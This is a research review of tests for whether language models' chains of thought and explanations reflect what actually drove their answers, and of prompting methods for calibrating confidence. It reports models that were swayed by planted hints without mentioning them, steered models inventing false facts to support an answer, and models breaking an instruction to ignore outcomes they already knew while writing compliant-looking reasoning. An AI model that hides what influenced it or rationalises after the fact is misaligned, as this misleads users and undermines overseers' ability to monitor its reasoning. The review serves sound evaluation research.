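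Neither these measures nor accuracy shows whether the reasons in an explanation are the ones that produced it. In data collected by Shen and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B answered 88.6% of a set of algebra questions correctly, against 75.3% for LLaMA 3.1 8B, but slightly more of its chains of thought were unfaithful (26% against 22%). The experts who labelled the chains agreed closely, but only after discussing them and discarding the cases they couldn't settle. Experiments that change the model's input provide firmer evidence.

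### Planted cues

In a planted-cue test, the tester adds a hint to a question and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. The test resembles the stockings study, but the tester can also ask the question without the hint to see what the model would have answered.

Turpin and colleagues used the method in 2023 and found that models wrote convincing reasons for answers that the cue had biased. In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering. According to *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, when these models used a hint, the rate at which they disclosed it was often below 20%.

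Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran a typical hint test on three small models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. They recorded each model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then hinted at a different option, chosen at random. The hint was a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the option is the answer, a metadata tag naming it, or black squares marking it, after worked examples in which the squares marked the right answer. They kept only the questions where the model switched to the hinted option, and had another model judge whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. At least 80% of the chains for switched answers did not mention it, including nearly all of those for the tags and squares. The judge agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% of the time, so these rates are approximate.

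Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) explain in *Catching rationalization in the act* why the tester needs the version without the hint. A model that gives the hinted answer may have followed the hint or may have chosen that answer anyway, and its explanation could read the same in both cases. They call the reasoning "motivated" if the model switched to the hinted option and "aligned" if it gave the same answer both times.

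The comparison also accounts for chance, since models sometimes change their answers for no reason. If chance caused most of the switches, many would have gone to options that nobody had hinted at. Mirtaheri and Belkin found that such switches were uncommon.

The share of motivated answers depends heavily on the hint and the questions. Mirtaheri and Belkin tested Qwen 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. The models switched most often when the conversation falsely showed that they had already given an answer and the user then asked them to explain it. An expert's opinion had less influence, and a metadata tag had the least. Hints also had less influence on algebra problems than on commonsense questions, perhaps because a calculation leaves less room for a plausible argument for the wrong option. The strongest hint closely resembles everyday use, since a person who asks "Why did you say A?"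 also gives the model an answer and asks for reasons.

### What an unmentioned cue proves

Zaman and Srivastava argue that an explanation that doesn't mention a cue may only be incomplete, though many researchers have taken the omission as proof that the reasoning was unfaithful. A model's computation involves a vast number of operations, so any short explanation in words has to leave things out. It can omit one influence and still be accurate about the others.

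Suppose a professor's hint favours option C on a physics question. The hint causes the model to make a mistake in its written calculation, which then gives C, and the explanation does not mention the hint. The model still got C from the calculation, so it did not write the steps afterwards to defend a settled answer. Zaman and Srivastava report that hints do affect answers partly through the chain of thought, even when the chain never mentions them.

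They also applied two other tests to the chains that the planted-cue test had classed as unfaithful. In the first, they replaced the chain with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for Llama 3.2 3B when the hint was black squares. In the second, they retrained the model to unlearn one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer without a chain changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step whose unlearning changed the answer. This test is lenient, because one such step is enough for the whole chain to count as faithful. Gemma 3 4B did relatively well on the first test and badly on the second, so the tests evidently measure different things.

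Their last argument comes from repeated sampling. If a model leaves the hint out only for brevity, it should sometimes mention it when it answers again. They drew 128 replies to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of a given number of replies would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B after 16 replies but stayed below 50% for the two Llama models. With tags and squares, extra replies made hardly any difference.

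The 90% figure is possible even if most replies omit the professor. If a model mentioned the professor in one reply out of eight, the chance of at least one mention in 16 replies would be 1 − (7/8)¹⁶, or about 88%, but someone who asked only once would get a reply without the mention seven times out of eight. The results for tags and squares also suggest that some omissions are unrelated to brevity.

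The objection is right about what the test proves. If adding a hint reliably switches the answer and the chain of thought omits the hint, the hint influenced the answer without the reader learning of it. That is a serious fault when the reader wants to know whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint. But it doesn't show that the model invented its stated reasons after settling on the answer. To show that, the tester also has to find out whether the answer depended on those reasons.

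### Reversed and altered questions

Hints from professors are artificial, and a model might behave better without them. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues avoided hints by asking models pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". They found that models systematically leaned towards yes or no on some questions, then wrote reasons to support that answer.

Suppose one user asks a model whether the Rhine is longer than the Loire, another asks whether the Loire is longer than the Rhine, and the model says yes to both. In both replies, it quotes lengths that make the first-named river longer. Each explanation looks fine by itself, but the two contradict each other. A single contradiction proves little, because the model may have recalled a length wrongly. If it says yes to both questions for many similar pairs, however, the lengths it quotes probably don't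 determine its answers.

This test does not require judging whether an explanation mentions something, but it only detects rationalisations that lead to contradictions. A model that always answers that the Rhine is longer will pass, regardless of how good its explanations are. The test also does not show what caused the lean towards yes.

A more general method is to check whether an explanation predicts what the model does next. Researchers use the term simulatability for how well an outside observer can work out a model's answers from its explanations. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and says the applicant's income is too low. The tester shows an observer this explanation and asks what the model will do if only the income is doubled. The observer predicts approval. If the model still rejects the application but approves it when only the postcode changes, the explanation was misleading.

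The observer also has to make predictions without seeing the explanation. Like the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study, an observer who knows how lenders usually behave will predict many decisions correctly whatever explanation the model gives. The explanation is scored only on how much it improves predictions over that baseline. Developers can also train a model to do well on this test.

Zaman and Srivastava note that an explanation may let an observer predict a model's answer without mentioning the hint that led to it. Such an explanation can still pass the test if none of the altered questions adds or removes the hint. Passing therefore shows only that an explanation holds for the kinds of change the tester tried.

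### Reading the answer before the reasoning

The tests so far work on any model, including one available only through a website. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also look for its answer before it has written any reasoning. As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small program trained to predict something from those numbers.

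*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* used a simple probe on five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered questions with two options, such as whether a sentence about sport was plausible. For each question, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token before the reasoning began, the colon after "Let's think step by step". They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer yes, did the same for no, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. For a new question, the probe predicts yes or no from how closely the activations align with this direction.

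Across the five models and four tasks, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 1.00, and it was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, the largest model, together with two further tests on 50 correctly answered questions per task. The researchers replaced the chain of thought with three dots in one test and with a similar chain that pointed to the wrong answer in the other.

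| Task | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Probe AUROC | Answers changed, reasoning removed | Answers changed, wrong reasoning supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4%, 87.8% | 0.999 | 2% | 70% |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8%, 88.6% | 0.996 | 0% | 18% |
| Judging sentences about sport | 77.8%, 89.0% | 0.956 | 52% | 54% |
| Logical deduction | 65.4%, 89.6% | 0.878 | 20% | 38% |

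The probe did worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning improved accuracy most. That fits the idea that the model works out such answers while writing. On anachronisms, written reasoning barely improved accuracy, the probe was nearly perfect, and removing the reasoning changed one answer in 50, so most of that reasoning looks post hoc.

But an answer that a probe can read early can still change. On the same anachronism questions, a wrong chain changed 70% of the answers. On the sports questions, the probe also predicted answers well, yet removing the chain changed half of them. The probe may be detecting something that usually leads to an answer rather than the answer itself. When the researchers translated the probes' directions back into words, they tended to get general concepts such as "impossible", not "yes" or "no".

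In a harder test, Mirtaheri and Belkin took only replies that did not mention the planted hint and used probes to predict, before any reasoning appeared, whether the model would switch its answer to follow the hint. AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82, which is well above guessing but too low to rely on for a single reply. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, which read the whole chain and judged whether the hint had decided the answer. The advantage was small for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-5 nano is a small model, and a stronger one might close the gap.

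Probes trained on a model's activations can recover which option a hint favoured. For Qwen 3 8B with an expert's hint, their accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, dropped nearly to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. The model seems to return to the hint as it settles on an answer. Yet probes could recover the hint with high accuracy even when the model did not follow it, so finding a hint in the activations doesn't show that the model used it.

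These probes also need a lot of preparation. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained theirs on thousands of questions, each asked with and without hints, and tested them only on multiple-choice questions. A probe built this way can't simply be applied to a model's explanation of why a bank failed.

### Steering the answer

A probe finds a correlation, so to test for a cause, a researcher can change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Mirtaheri and Belkin leave this for later work, but *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports such an experiment. The researchers used a method called steering. While a model wrote its reasoning, they repeatedly added the probe's direction to its activations to push it from a correct yes towards no, or from a correct no towards yes. As a control, they added equally large vectors in random directions at right angles to the probe's.

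Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than random steering, the control, in every combination of model and task. The difference was greatest in the larger models, where random steering changed fewer answers. Strong random steering changed up to about half of the answers, as guessing between two options would.

The reasoning often changed to fit the new answer. One model that had correctly judged a sentence about sport switched its answer after the push and claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the answer contradicted it. When asked whether limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, a model wrote that they were, then answered that they weren't.

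The Messi case is close to a demonstration of post-hoc rationalisation, since the researchers pushed the model towards an answer and it produced a false fact in support. But such cases were a minority. In a random sample of 200 steered replies, GPT-5 mini found false premises that led logically to the answer in 47, and true premises with an answer that did not follow in 40. In another 108, the premises were false and the answer did not follow from them, which looks more like damaged reasoning than rationalisation. When GPT-5 mini classified the same 200 replies again, 18.5% of the labels changed.

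The researchers also kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so some of the effect may have come from making the word "yes" or "no" more likely, without any earlier commitment. Stopping the push just before the answer would separate the two explanations, but they did not try this.

The result may not carry over to reasoning models. When both experiments were repeated on one such model, GPT-OSS 20B, the probe was much worse at predicting the answer in advance on every task except anachronisms, where its AUROC was above 0.9. Steering changed hardly more answers than the control and had little effect even on anachronisms, perhaps because this model relies more on what it writes.

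## Asking for alternatives, counterarguments and several estimates

People who explain a second plausible outcome often become less sure of the first, and a language model can be prompted to do the same in a sentence or two. Whether this reduces the model's overconfidence depends on the exact request. The best results come from having the model rate rival answers in separate conversations, then scaling the ratings down so that they total 100%. On factual questions, this improved both calibration and discrimination. Asking a model whether it could be wrong can bring out missing objections, but the main demonstration of this did not measure confidence. Averaging several estimates of the same probability helped some models and harmed others.

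The studies below used trivia, probability puzzles, causal reasoning problems and short everyday situations. None tested whether considering other explanations makes a model's confidence in its explanation of a known event more accurate, so applying their results to such explanations is an extrapolation.

### Four different requests

Suppose a model has blamed a website outage on an expired security certificate. A user who wants it to consider other explanations could send any of these prompts.

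| Prompt | Example wording | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Open question about error | "Could you be wrong?" | Text, usually without a number |
| Reasons against the answer | "Give the strongest reason to think the certificate did not cause the outage. Then say how likely it is that it did." | An objection and one probability |
| Rival explanations, each with a probability | "Name three other causes that would account for the outage." Then, in a new conversation for each cause: "How likely is it that a full disk was the main cause?" | Several probabilities that should not add up to more than 100% |
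| Several estimates of one probability | "Give five estimates of the probability that the certificate caused the outage, with a weight for each." | Five numbers to average, without reasons |

These requests are easy to confuse, but only some of them require a model to consider an alternative. A model can answer "Could you be wrong?" with "Yes, that is always possible", or give five estimates between 85% and 95%, without considering the disk.

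A premortem is a way to ask for reasons against the answer, for instance "Suppose we renew the certificate and the site stays down. Why?" Differential diagnosis is a way to ask for rival explanations. Doctors list the conditions that fit a patient's symptoms and look for a test that would tell them apart.

All of these prompts except the open question can also make a model write more before it states its confidence, which may itself affect that confidence. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that models became more confident when they reasoned before answering, especially when their answers were wrong. A fair comparison therefore needs a control in which the model writes a similar amount without considering alternatives.

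### Asking "could you be wrong?"

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) tried the open question on ChatGPT-4o in July 2025, using three cases in which the model's first answer left out something important. In one case, he asked the model to assign the name Sara or John to each of 14 words. It assigned Sara to all seven words about home and family and John to all seven about work. Another case was a multiple-choice question about a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ researchers had made up. The model picked one of the patients described, although "I don't know or cannot answer" was among the options.

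In the remaining case, Hills asked about the "too much choice" effect, the idea that people who face more options choose less often or are less satisfied. The model explained the effect and the evidence for it, but did not mention a meta-analysis of 50 experiments that found an average effect of virtually zero.

Hills then asked the model "Could you be wrong?" and got replies that its word pairs followed gender stereotypes, that the disorder appeared to be fictional, and that the evidence on choice was disputed. He ran each case more than ten times, with the same kind of reply each time. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 gave comparable results. This is good evidence that a model can often produce an important objection it first left out, and that a user can get it without knowing what to ask for.

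However, Hills did not record the model's confidence before or after the question, so the demonstration does not show any improvement in calibration. It also had no control condition. A neutral follow-up such as "Tell me more" might have brought up the disputed evidence too, because the model had room for a second reply. And since every first answer had a known flaw, the test could not show whether the model would also answer "Yes, I could be wrong" and list objections after a good answer. If it would, the question doesn't help a user tell good answers from bad ones.

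Hills takes the reply about stereotypes as evidence that the model can recognise its own biases. The reply may well be true, but the model could read the finished list when it wrote it, and anyone else reading the list could have said the same. The reply is also an after-the-fact explanation and needs the same checks as any other.

Hills also suggests repeating the question until the model runs out of criticisms. When he did this with a moral dilemma, the model eventually named omission bias, a preference for harm caused by inaction over harm caused by action, which earlier research had found in such models. But a long enough list of criticisms will include almost any well-known bias, so this is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Long lists of alternatives also increased hindsight bias in people, and he did not test whether repeated questioning has a similar effect on models.

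### Objections and opponents

Asking for reasons against an answer at least requires the model to produce an objection. *CritiCal* (2025) describes one such prompt, which asks the model to re-examine the question, its first reasoning and any ambiguities or logical gaps, and then revise both its answer and its confidence. Both can change, so a tester has to report accuracy and average confidence separately.

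Longer prompts make it hard to tell which instruction had an effect. One of the prompts tested in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) has instructions to list relevant factors, evaluate potential biases or uncertainties, combine the factors and adjust the estimate. If forecasts improved, listing the factors might have caused the improvement even if evaluating biases had no effect.

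A second model can supply the objections instead. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had two models debate causal reasoning problems, and their confidence in the answer they agreed on rose sharply. Models did not become less confident when they defended their answers against criticism, and those that gave in often became more confident in their opponent's answer. They were also more likely to give in to a confident opponent.

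The debates corrected 577 wrong answers that the first model had given with more than 90% confidence. The net gain in accuracy also depends on how many right answers the debates overturned. The models' agreement is not a good reason for a user to trust an answer, since confidence rose after most kinds of exchange. The debating models were also not quite devil's advocates, because they argued for answers they had reached themselves, while a devil's advocate has to object to right answers as well as wrong ones.

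Tests of counterarguments can also go wrong if they change who appears to have written the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), a preprint, found that models were less overconfident and better calibrated when their own answer appeared in the user's message, even without a counterargument. If a tester pastes the answer into a new message with an objection, the pasting alone could explain any improvement.

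### Rating rival answers separately

Asking a model about rival answers can reveal overconfidence that a single probability would not. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that has no information about who Kang Ji-hwan is. Asked in separate conversations how likely it is that he was born in 1980 and in 1990, the model gives 60% each time. He cannot have been born in both years, yet the probabilities add up to 120%, so the model is overconfident.

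Wang and Stengel-Eskin propose that when a model has little knowledge about a claim, including the claim in the prompt raises the model's confidence in it, an effect they call suggestibility. To test this, they had Qwen3 8B answer 1,000 trivia questions and generate ten candidate answers to each. They measured its confidence in each candidate separately. On average, its total confidence across the candidates was higher for questions it had got wrong. Low confidence in every candidate when the model lacked the relevant knowledge would have made the total lower for those questions.

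Their method, DiNCo, turns this into a correction. The model answers a question, generates several rivals to its answer, and rates the answer and each rival in separate conversations. A small additional model compares the claims and gives less weight to rivals that repeat each other or that could be true at the same time as the original answer. Then:

corrected confidence = confidence in the answer ÷ (confidence in the answer + weighted confidence in the rivals)

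If the sum in brackets is less than 1, DiNCo leaves the confidence as it was, so this step never raises it. Suppose the model gives 60% to 1980, 60% to 1990 and 30% to 1985. The total is 150%, so its corrected confidence in 1980 is 0.6 ÷ 1.5, or 40%. Finally, DiNCo reruns the original question several times, finds the share of replies that agree with the answer, and averages that share with the corrected confidence.

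The method does not change the answer, so accuracy stays the same. The table shows its effect on confidence for Qwen3 8B on trivia questions and GPT-4.1 on a harder set of factual questions. Lower calibration error and higher AUROC are better.

| Method | Qwen3 8B, calibration error | Qwen3 8B, AUROC | GPT-4.1, calibration error | GPT-4.1, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking whether the answer is right | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
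| Agreement among ten replies | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Rival answers only | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| DiNCo (rivals plus agreement) | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| DiNCo using only the model's written output | – | – | 0.161 | 0.605 |

Rating alternative answers improved AUROC and calibration in both models compared with only asking whether the answer was right, so the alternatives helped to identify doubtful answers.

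Extra computation is unlikely to explain DiNCo's better results. Wang and Stengel-Eskin gave the agreement method ten replies and DiNCo five rivals and five replies, so DiNCo used 32% more computation. But when they gave the agreement method 100 replies on Qwen3 8B, it used 7.6 times as much computation as DiNCo and still did not match it. The quality of the rivals also mattered. Without the weights for repeated and compatible rivals, the calibration error of the rival step rose from 0.171 to 0.358, worse than with no correction.

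The last row of the table matters most to ordinary users, because the full method needs the model's token probabilities, which many chatbots don't provide. With written answers alone, GPT-4.1 was still better calibrated than with the agreement method, but its AUROC was only 0.605, against 0.750 for agreement among ten replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern, with AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.748. A user who only wanted to know which answers to check would have done better to ask each question ten times and compare the replies.

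Discrimination did not clearly improve on longer text either. Wang and Stengel-Eskin also tested individual claims in biographies, the part of their study most like a written explanation. With Qwen3 8B, DiNCo had a calibration error of 0.076, compared with 0.162 for the agreement method, but AUROC was nearly the same (0.767 and 0.771).

### One conversation or several

Requesting all the rival answers at once takes less computation. In 2023, Tian and colleagues tested this as Top-K prompting, where a model gives its K best guesses and a probability for each. Researchers now use it mainly for comparison with newer methods. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's main results, Top-K prompting had a lower calibration error than the direct question for three of six models and a higher AUROC for only one, Gemma 3 4B. The formats also differed, because Top-K prompting used probabilities the model wrote as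 numbers, while the direct question used its token probabilities for "yes" and "no".

Wang and Stengel-Eskin argue that a model that sees all the candidates together can make the probabilities add up by simple arithmetic, which hides the inconsistency that DiNCo needs. The preprint *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) gives an example of how much this can matter. It uses character sketches, such as one of Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking and recording birds. The statement that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club can't be more probable than the statement that he drives a long-haul truck.

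Across 20 sketches, Qwen3 8B rated the combined statement 13.0 percentage points higher than the single one when Jhang asked about them in separate conversations. When it rated all the statements in one reply, it rated the combined statement 2.8 points lower. Its answers were more consistent in the single reply, even though it had no additional information about Tomasz.

Another of Jhang's experiments suggests that separate conversations are not always necessary. Four models estimated the probabilities of three options that covered every possibility, in problems with a known correct probability. When they had to make the three numbers add up to 100% in one reply, their average error was 8.7 points. It fell to 7.4 when Jhang dropped that requirement and rescaled the numbers afterwards, and to 7.0 when the models rated each option in a separate conversation. The difference between 7.4 and 7.0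 was too small to distinguish from chance, and neither change reliably improved how often the models ranked the right option first. However, the models were given the options in these problems, whereas a model explaining an event has to think of the rival explanations itself.

*Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses the phrase "consider the alternative" for another kind of request, in which ChatGPT accepts or rejects six gambles in one reply instead of judging them one by one. The researchers wanted to know whether this stopped the model from imitating biases that people had shown in experiments. When the model judged the gambles together, the difference between the experimental conditions appeared only for the gamble whose possible gain and loss were equal. This result concerns the model's choices and doesn't show whether its confidence was justified.

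### Averaging several estimates

Jhang's preprint also tests a version of Herzog and Hertwig's averaging method on models. The model gives five estimates of the same probability in one reply, each with a weight, and the weighted average counts as its answer.

For Tomasz, the truck driver and birdwatcher, GPT-6.1 Sol gave estimates of 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. When Jhang asked for a single number, it said 2%. A model writes each estimate after seeing the earlier ones, so the estimates are not independent, and there is no particular reason to expect their errors to cancel.

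The study includes a test of hindsight on 90 everyday situations from a public dataset, each with two possible outcomes. Jhang used six configurations, meaning a model with fixed settings. Two of them were the same Gemini model with low and high reasoning effort. Every configuration answered under four conditions, once for each outcome:

- **Foresight:** the model reads the situation and estimates the probability of the outcome.
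- **Hindsight with an instruction:** the model learns that the outcome happened, then has to set it aside and reconstruct a prediction from the situation alone.
- **Hindsight without the instruction:** the model learns the outcome and answers the same question about its earlier prediction, but nothing tells it to set the outcome aside.
- **Confirmation:** the model learns the outcome and answers the original foresight question again. Since the outcome has happened, Jhang counts any answer below 100% as an error.

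The table gives the hindsight shifts and the confirmation errors, all in percentage points. Each shift without the instruction is the sum of two averages in Jhang's appendix.

| Configuration | Shift without instruction, one estimate | Shift with instruction, one estimate | Shift with instruction, five estimates | Confirmation error, one estimate | Confirmation error, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
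| GPT-6.1 Sol | +46.0 | −2.3 | −2.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.8 | −3.2 | −1.4 | 24.9 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | +9.0 | −2.0 | −0.3 | 6.2 | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −3.1 | −4.0 | +0.5 | 24.3 | 25.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +49.6 | 0.0 | +6.2 | 7.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | +46.4 | −7.8 | −2.0 | 6.0 | 25.1 |

With the instruction and a single estimate, the average shift was negative in the four configurations for which Jhang had planned a test (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini). After learning that an event had happened, these models gave it a slightly lower probability than before. Fischhoff's students, who received a similar instruction, shifted in the other direction. The appendix also shows a negative shift for Qwen3 8B and almost none for gpt-oss-120b. The planned tests were for a positive shift, so the negative shifts are a secondary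 finding. For low-effort Gemini, the ordinary 95% interval just reaches zero.

These results do not show that models are immune to hindsight bias. Without the instruction, three configurations shifted by 46 to 50 points, several times as much as people usually do. They may have treated the question as being about an event already known to have happened. Either way, a few words in the prompt changed the result far more than asking for five estimates did.

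Jhang also cautions that models may have seen the situations in training, since they are public, and that the wording of the reconstruction question or random variation in the foresight estimates may also have influenced the shift. The study does not establish which of these, if any, made the shift negative.

Asking for five estimates moved the shift upwards in every configuration except GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 8B started below zero, so the increase brought them closer to zero, which looks like an improvement. In gpt-oss-120b, which started at zero, it created a hindsight bias of 6.2 points. Under Jhang's rules for the planned tests, only the changes in Claude and high-effort Gemini count as confirmed.

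Confirmation errors rose by 10.7 points in gpt-oss-120b and fell by 4.2 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. Part of the rise may be arithmetic, because if a model's single estimate would be 100%, adding different estimates can only lower the average. Claude started about 25 points below 100%, so its average could move either way. Averaging is a poor choice when the prompt has already settled the question.

The planned part of the study covered five biases, including hindsight and the influence of irrelevant numbers. Jhang specified 45 tests in advance, not all of them about asking for five estimates, and 11 gave results that held up after allowing for missing data. Ten of those 11 effects were smaller than the threshold Jhang had set for a difference that matters. Only the increased error in gpt-oss-120b was clearly above it.

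A later experiment in the same preprint tested whether extra written work could do better than extra estimates. Four models solved probability problems that required updating an initial estimate with new evidence. Their average error was 5.1 points when they gave one number, 7.8 when they gave several estimates and 10.5 when they also gave weights. When the prompt told them to work through the arithmetic and then give one number, the average error was 0.8.

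On problems that described the same facts either as success rates or as failure rates, asking for several weighted estimates reduced the error from 7.9 points to 2.1, mostly because one model, Gemma 4 26B, improved a lot. Plain reasoning through the arithmetic reduced the error to zero.

The spread of the estimates may be more useful than their average. When models estimated factual quantities, wider spreads tended to come with larger errors in all six configurations (correlations of 0.57 to 0.90). For GPT-6.1 Sol, answers in the half with the narrower spread were typically off by about 3%, and answers in the half with the wider spread by a factor of about 1.5. The spread could therefore help users decide which answers to check. But Jhang thought of the analysis after seeing the results, did not test it on new questions, and did not compare it with asking for a single estimate several times.

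### A procedure and its control

To apply these methods to explanations of known events, it makes most sense to start with rival explanations, which have the best evidence behind them. A tester needs a few hundred failures with known causes, such as planted software faults. For each case:

1. In a new conversation, give the model the evidence and ask for the main cause of the failure and the probability that this explanation is right.
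2. Ask for two or three other possible main causes, and for an observation that would distinguish each of them from the original.
3. In a new conversation for each cause, including the original one, give the same evidence and ask how likely it is that this was the main cause. Use the same wording each time and don't reveal which cause the model chose.
4. Add up the probabilities. If they exceed 100%, divide the probability of the original cause by the total.

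In the invented website outage, the model might give 90% to the expired certificate, 50% to a full disk and 40% to a faulty database update. The total is 180%, so the corrected confidence in the certificate is 0.9 ÷ 1.8, or 50%. The engineer can use the observations from the second step to decide what to check, such as how full the disk was.

The word "main" matters because causes often work together. Long-dated bonds, rising interest rates and departing depositors may all have been necessary for a bank to fail. A model could rightly give each a high probability, and dividing each probability by the total would then make the model underconfident. The procedure suits failures with a single cause, or competing explanations that each give a complete account of what happened, so that only one can be true.

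For the control, the tester asks the model to explain each case from scratch, repeating this once for every conversation the procedure uses. The confidence is the share of replies that name the original cause. This takes roughly the same computation but never asks for alternatives. The comparison is demanding because agreement among replies separated correct from incorrect answers better than DiNCo did when both methods could use only the written output of GPT-4.1 or Gemini.

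The tester should compare accuracy, average confidence, Brier score, calibration error and AUROC. If average confidence falls but AUROC is no higher than in the control, considering rival explanations has not helped to identify the wrong ones. The procedure does not test for hindsight bias, which requires a separate estimate made without knowledge of the outcome.

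## Instructing a model to ignore the outcome, or withholding it

Blinding means leaving information, such as the outcome, out of a model's prompt so that it cannot affect the answer. This doesn't work if the model learned the outcome in training. Testers then often use simulated ignorance, which means telling the model to answer as if it had not learned the outcome.

Where possible, it is better to withhold the outcome from a model (blinding) than to tell the model to ignore it. In a test of nine models, telling them to forget the outcome moved their forecasts about halfway to those they make when they don't know it. In another experiment, such instructions moved models' answers further from the ones they gave when blinded. Most of this evidence comes from 2026 preprints, and the experiment on blinding covered only two models.

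### Telling a model to forget recent years

Researchers who test models as forecasters may wait months for results if they ask about future events. Questions about past events can be scored immediately, but they test forecasting only if the model doesn't know the outcomes, and each new generation of models has learned more recent news. So some researchers try to simulate ignorance by asking about past events and telling the model to use only what was known before a certain date.

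Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can ignore an outcome when told to. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. About 200 had resolved before any of the models' training data ended, so every model had probably seen the answers. The other 276 or so resolved after all the models' training data ended. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023, which was earlier than any of the answers. If the two sets were equally hard, a model that followed this instruction would do equally well on both.

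None of the nine did. The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier score between questions whose answers the models had seen and questions whose answers they couldn't have seen. It worked far better for business questions (91%) than for politics and geopolitics (33%). Li and colleagues suspect that elections and wars get so much coverage that models remember them too firmly to set them aside.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning as well made little difference. The three models that Li and colleagues classed as reasoning models had a remaining gap of 0.086 when they answered directly and 0.097 when they reasoned first. For the other six, the gaps were 0.064 and 0.067. GPT-4o checked the written reasoning for facts from after the date and found them in only 1.2% of the reasoning models' chains and 1.8% of the others', so a reader looking for such facts would have missed most of the leak. The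 reasoning models' chains were also more often logically consistent than the other models' (99.4% against 96.7%).

Li and colleagues conclude that training taught the reasoning models to write compliant-looking arguments for answers they recalled. The comparison is too weak to establish that, because the three reasoning models may simply recall more, and the other group includes gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI also trained to reason at length.

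Some answers plainly show the leak. Asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited ratifications by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which came after the cutoff date it was supposed to observe. Other answers cannot be judged from the text. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by the start of 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that such ceasefires are rare, suggested 10–20% as a rough starting point, and answered 4%. It may have known the outcome and written a respectable argument for it, but a cautious forecaster without that knowledge could have written the same thing.

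### Were the later questions just harder?

If the later questions were harder, the models would do worse on them even without any leak. Li and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on questions from the last three months of 2024. They put the end of the training data at September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so GPT-5.1's data should have included none of the answers and DeepSeek-V3.2's many of them.

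GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 on the same questions (lower is better). These scores are equivalent to always giving 55% and 63%, respectively, to the outcome that occurred. On questions too recent for both models, DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so better forecasting alone doesn't explain its lower score. Each model's score also got sharply worse at its own cutoff rather than at a common date. The two main sets were about equally hard for human forecasters on Metaculus, who scored 0.232 and 0.243 with their predictions from the first two weeks of each question.

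This is good evidence that remembered outcomes caused much of the gap, but the cutoff date for DeepSeek-V3.2 is uncertain. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has no published cutoff. The paper's tests imply that its knowledge of financial facts ends in the third quarter of 2024, the same quarter as GPT-5's. This makes the comparison less clean, although DeepSeek-V3.2 could still recall who won an election in November without recalling that month's share prices.

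The 48% also comes from a single instruction, and other wordings may do better. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found both potential and limits in such prompts. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that, across three models, two prompts based on recall consistently beat direct answers and step-by-step reasoning. The gains were largest where the forbidden knowledge was only causally related to the question. However, beating other prompts does not show that a model answers as it would without that knowledge.

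### What models say they know

A tester might try asking the model which outcomes it knows and discarding those. Qian and colleagues tested this with FinDendro, a set of 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, such as monthly inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. A model had to pick the right value from three or four options. A separate prompt listed every option twice, once with a claim to know the value and once as a guess. To measure knowledge, the researchers excluded figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's. On the remaining questions, guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

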